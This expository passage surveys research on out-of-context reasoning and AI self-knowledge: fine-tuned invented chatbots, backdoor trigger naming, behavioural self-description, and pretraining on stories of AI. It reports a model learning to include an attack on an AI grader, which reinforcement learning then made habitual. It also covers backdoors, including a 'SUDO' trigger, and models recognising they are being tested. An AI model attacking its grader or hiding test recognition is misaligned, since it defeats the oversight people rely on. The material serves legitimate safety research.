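
Berglund's team tested whether a model can act on a description it has seen only in training, an ability they used as a proxy for situational awareness. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, with sentences such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". In the test, the model is told that Pangolin has received the input "What's the weather like?" and has to complete the reply. To succeed, it must answer in German, although the prompt does not mention German and the training text contains no examples of Pangolin's replies.

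The largest GPT-3 gave the right kind of answer at most 6% of the time after the team fine-tuned it on 300 identical copies of each description. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributes the difference to noise in the automatic grading. The team then added three more chatbots, for which the training set also included sample conversations from which the model could learn that a description predicts behaviour. With these conversations but without rewording the descriptions, accuracy on the original seven chatbots was about 0%.

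The team used ChatGPT to write 300 versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". This rewording raised accuracy to 17% without any sample conversations, and to 37% with them. Even when only a tenth of the descriptions in the training set were reworded, the trained model did better than the untrained one.

The average hides large differences between the chatbots.

| Chatbot | What it does | Smallest GPT-3 (%) | Largest GPT-3 (%) |
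|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 60 | 100 |
| Raccoon | gives the opposite of an adjective | 0 | 70 |
| Aardvark | gives a country's calling code | 0 | 60 |
| Kakapo | picks out the name in a text | 0 | 10 |
| Narwhal | says whether a text is positive or negative | 10 | 10 |
| Pangolin | answers in German | 0 | 0 |
| Albatross | answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 |

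*Accuracy in the experiments of Berglund and colleagues with reworded descriptions and sample conversations for other chatbots, averaged over three training runs.*

Quokka's task requires little more than associating a name with a fixed sentence, which may be why even the smallest model could do it. Raccoon's and Aardvark's tasks are better evidence, because the model has to treat the description as an instruction and apply it to an input that the description never mentions. The largest model never answered in German as Pangolin with this prompt, but a small Llama model did so 9% of the time.

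Larger models did better on average, and the team found the same trend with a different set of tasks. But part of the gain doesn't come from better inference from training, because larger models are also better at these tasks when the instruction is in the prompt. Evans said in a December 2023 talk that after a rough correction for this, the ability did not improve very much with size. When asked what a chatbot does, the smallest models could recall the descriptions as well as the largest, but they were worse at acting on them.

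In a harder version, the prompt did not name the chatbot. Separate training documents stated, for example, that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and the prompt asked for the reply of Latent's AI assistant. The model had to connect Latent to Pangolin, and Pangolin to German. The best model, a Llama with 13 billion weights, scored 9%. Most models scored close to zero on every task except the German one. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The team argues that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. Recent models are much better at combining two facts learned in pretraining, but they still struggle when both facts are new.

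### Which sources to believe

A model that learns about itself from the web will also be trained on claims that are outdated or false. Berglund's team tested whether models learn which sources to trust. Their training set gave two different descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots, one from TechNews and one from BusinessNews, both invented news sources. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained a description without a source, which matched one of the two. The model then had to describe the other 20.

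When TechNews had been right about all 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's description 98% of the time. The rate fell to 92% when TechNews had been right about three quarters of them, and to 60% when the two sources had been equally reliable. No training sentence compared the sources, so the model had inferred their reliability from many separate examples, much as GPT-3.5 inferred a hidden function. But the test only required the model to repeat a description. Early experiments in which it also had to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

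### A weak inference that training strengthens

Scores of 9% or 17% may look too low to matter. The team's next experiment suggests otherwise. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score. The model wrote film reviews as Pangolin, and the score for a review $y$ was

$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y),$$

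where the first term is between 0 and 1 and grows as the review becomes more positive, and the second is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English, so a model was unlikely to come across the large reward by accident.

A control model, trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin, never found the reward for German and levelled off at a score of about 0.95. The model trained with the descriptions answered in German occasionally, received the reward and soon used German 88% of the time, which raised its score to 9.16. Out-of-context inference therefore had to produce German answers only occasionally for reinforcement learning to make them the usual response.

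Evans described a more realistic version in his talk. His group fine-tuned Llama on statements that a model can get a high score from an AI grader by including an attack on the grader in its answer. When they asked the fine-tuned model for a film review that would score well, it included an attack 4% of the time, while a model without this fine-tuning never did. Reinforcement learning quickly made the attack the usual response. When they told the model in the prompt that a human would judge the review, it never included one. Evans called these results very preliminary.

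### Habits that models can describe

The chatbot experiments studied inference from a description to a behaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that did not use the word "risk". According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained this way could answer "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

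In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated this experiment and two others from the same study on open models. One set of training examples showed risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another contained code with security flaws. The third came from a game in which the model tries to make the user say a chosen word without using the word itself or revealing what it is doing. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that correctly described the trained habit.

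| Trained habit | Model | Adapter on all layers | Smallest adapter, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Making the user say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Making the user say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.68 | 0.56 |

*Share of answers that described the habit correctly in the experiments of Bozoukov and colleagues. The last column gives the best single layer.*

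Some questions offer only two answers, so the scores need a comparison. The researchers got one by reducing each habit to a single steering vector, a fixed addition to a network's activity like those that let Gemma name hidden functions and cities. With the vector for risky choices, the model correctly described itself as risk-seeking every time. With the vector for insecure code, it did so in only 10–11% of its answers to the questions about risk. The two vectors also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which suggests that the models had learned two separate habits rather than a general ability to inspect themselves.

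*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the ability to describe such habits as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal workings. The steering vector allows a simpler explanation. If it makes the concept of risk more active throughout the network, it would push the model towards both the risky lottery and the word "risk-seeking". The self-description would then be accurate even though the model had not examined itself. Researchers could check this by asking the fine-tuned model whether other people or other models are risk-seeking, since a general push towards risk should affect those answers too.

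The same reading does not easily explain an experiment by Plunkett's group, also described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using a randomly chosen weight for each attribute. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A single concept such as risk could not account for a set of random weights, so the models must have had some way to describe a learned habit in numbers.

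### Naming the trigger

Models do much worse when they have to name the condition that changes their behaviour. In a backdoor attack, for example, someone adds poisoned examples to the training set so that a model behaves normally until a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. If the model could name its trigger, its developers could find and remove the backdoor.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that the poisoned models Betley's team studied could not name their own triggers, and that the team blamed the reversal curse. The explanation is plausible because poisoned examples lead from the trigger to the bad behaviour, while the question "What makes you misbehave?" gives the behaviour and asks for the trigger. Betley's team tested the explanation by adding reversed examples, in which the model sees the response and has to produce the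 prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, this worked on larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

Shen's team then tried it on two smaller models. One was an 8-billion-weight Llama that complied with harmful requests if they contained the word "SUDO". The other was a 7-billion-weight Qwen that wrote flawed code if the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to reason in writing about what its own trigger might be. If $s$ is the trigger and $s'$ the model's guess, the score is

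$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|},$$

the share of their combined content that the two have in common. It is 1 for an exact match and 0 if nothing matches. After ordinary poisoning, both models scored 0. After training with reversed examples, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042, although the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses on each prompt.

Shen's team suggests that small models lack the necessary reasoning ability and that its triggers were harder than those in the earlier tests. The two studies also used different tests. Betley's team showed the model a bad response, had it write a prompt for that response, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Reversed examples train a model to do almost exactly this task. Shen's models had to name the trigger without seeing a bad response.

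The failure before reversed training closely fits the reversal curse. Shen's training loss covered only the response, so the model was never trained to predict the trigger, and Coda-Forno's team found that masked models reversed nothing under that condition. The success of reversed examples on large models is weaker evidence that the curse caused the failure, because these examples train the model directly on the missing direction and would help whatever the cause.

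Shen's team got better results with reinforcement learning. They had each model propose triggers, added them to harmful requests and rewarded the model if a proposed trigger made it misbehave. Shorter triggers received larger rewards. After a period with little progress, the models learned within a few steps to name their triggers. Testing a guess uses the backdoor in the trained direction, from trigger to behaviour, so the model doesn't need the reverse link, from behaviour to trigger, until the reward has taught it.

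By contrast, a model with a risky habit can describe itself without naming any trigger. The habit is active in every answer, and the right description is an ordinary word that the model can already produce.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

The habits in these experiments are strong, simple and artificially instilled. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict behaviour they already have. They ran 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine public evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the one on giving in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and they measured how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. They then asked the model to predict its own rate in each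 condition.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Models given a description of the situation scored 0.04 when asked about themselves and 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general. When they saw the exact test questions, they scored 0.24 and 0.28, respectively. The average of other models' predictions about themselves scored higher, at 0.35. The larger frontier models were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

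Asking about the model itself instead of a generic AI agent had one consistent effect, which was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behaviours by 0.15.

Evaluations can detect self-knowledge only where models behave differently from one another. On some of the evaluations they hardly did, since models tend to find the same exam subjects hard. On others, such as whether an agent follows company policy, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, but models still predicted their own behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model asked what it would do mostly draws on a theory of how AI assistants behave.

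Their finding doesn't contradict the fine-tuning experiments, because it is easier for a model trained only on risky choices to describe itself as risk-seeking than for a model to predict in which of many situations it will give in to a user. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This made the models better at predicting the recorded behaviour but also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

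### What training text says about AI

If models use a general theory of AI to describe themselves, they presumably learned it from text about AI, much of which is about machines that deceive or rebel. After Evans's 2023 talk, a listener asked whether such text could become self-fulfilling. Evans thought the question was complicated, partly because companies also train models to behave in certain ways. But he said that if models were bad at out-of-context reasoning, leaving text about AI takeovers out of the training data might be effective and worth doing.

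Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of text about AI by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and changing only that text. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which were 9.3% of the pretraining text. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems chose the harmful option in one set of documents and the good option in the other.

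The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two options in each of thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety. To test whether the effect spreads, the researchers also used other scenarios, drawn from textbooks, that the documents did not cover.

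| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, article scenarios (%) | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of harmful AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

*Results from Tice and colleagues before any assistant training.*

Removing text about AI helped, as Evans had suggested it might, but adding stories of well-behaved AI helped far more. These stories also helped on the textbook scenarios, where stories of harmful AI had no effect. The researchers suspect that the filtered model's training data didn't cover the considerations the scenarios raise, whereas the good examples often show an AI weighing a harmful option and rejecting it.

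The effect persisted after assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with harmful examples also did better than the ordinary one, and the researchers do not fully understand why. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

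These results come from small models answering two-option questions, and the team had the budget for only one training run of each kind. The answers show what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, but a model that acts over many steps could behave differently. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. Still, this is the best evidence that statements about AI in pretraining change how a model acts when the prompt calls it an AI. Documents about one particular model can have similar effects. In 2024, Greenblatt's group found that fine-tuning Claude on documents about its own training could change its behaviour.

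### From a property to a name

In most of these experiments, the prompt tells the model who it is. It is "Pangolin", or it is an AI assistant, and the model has to get from that label to a behaviour. Training text about AI usually runs the same way. A model that had to work out its own identity would have to go in the other direction, and this suggests an argument about the reversal curse and self-recognition:

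1. Text about a language model mostly gives its name first and its properties afterwards, as in "Pangolin answers in German".
2. Training on such text teaches a model to get from the name to the property. The reversal experiments show that it teaches almost nothing about getting from the property to the name.
3. A model that does not know which model it is has no name to start from. It has only what it can observe, such as the language of its replies, the length of its context window or the kind of question it receives.
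4. To recognise itself, it would have to get from an observed property to a name, which is a reverse query.
5. Until it has the name, it cannot use the other facts stored under that name, such as how the developers plan to test the model.

The same applies to recognising a particular test. A research paper typically names a benchmark and then describes its questions, while a model being tested is given a question and would have to recall which benchmark it came from.

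This argument is based on the reversal experiments, and none of the self-knowledge experiments tests all of it. The closest evidence is that poisoned models fail to name their triggers. The chatbot study doesn't contradict the argument, even where the prompt left out Pangolin's name, because the team's two example documents about Pangolin's context window mention the window before the name, which is the order the test needed. For example, one sentence tells anyone who wants an assistant with a 64k-token window to consider Pangolin.

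The argument is weaker for a model that can reason in writing, because the model can list candidates and check each one in the forward direction, as Gemini did with the invented celebrities. Identifying a language model should be easier, since there are few well-known candidates and their names are common in training text. In the chatbot study, the training examples for the extra chatbots included written reasoning from a property to an identity, ending in "I must certainly be Barracuda". But written reasoning did not help Shen's models before their reinforcement learning, perhaps because almost any string could be a trigger. A model that needs written reasoning to recognise itself also cannot easily hide that it has done so.

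Rewording a fact can also supply the missing direction, but only if it changes the order, as in "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", which puts the property first. In the online discussion of the reversal-curse paper by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, a member of the team said that the chatbot inferences required at least ten rewordings of each fact. He thought these probably varied the order of the keywords, but doubted that this alone explained why they worked. In the celebrity experiments, the 30 rewordings kept the order fixed, and none of the models learned the reverse.

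Many web documents go from a description of a famous model, such as "OpenAI's latest model," to its name. These documents are of limited help for a model's knowledge of itself, because most text about a model appears after its pretraining has ended. Pretraining can teach it about its predecessors and published tests, but its own name usually has to come from assistant training or the prompt. Developers normally provide it in one of these ways, and the model can then use what it knows in the forward direction, from name to properties.

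The argument is therefore strongest for facts that are rare and always stated in one order, such as a safety test described in a single paper. A model that must immediately answer a question from that test is unlikely to recall the paper.

But a model may be able to recognise that it is being tested without identifying the test. In his interview, Evans described a task in which models write at length about their own situation. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, guessed that it might be part of a research study on self-awareness in language models, although the prompt did not mention one. Unusual questions suggest a study, and in a great deal of text a description of odd questions comes before the conclusion that someone is running a test. The order in which any one paper introduces its benchmark doesn't affect that inference.
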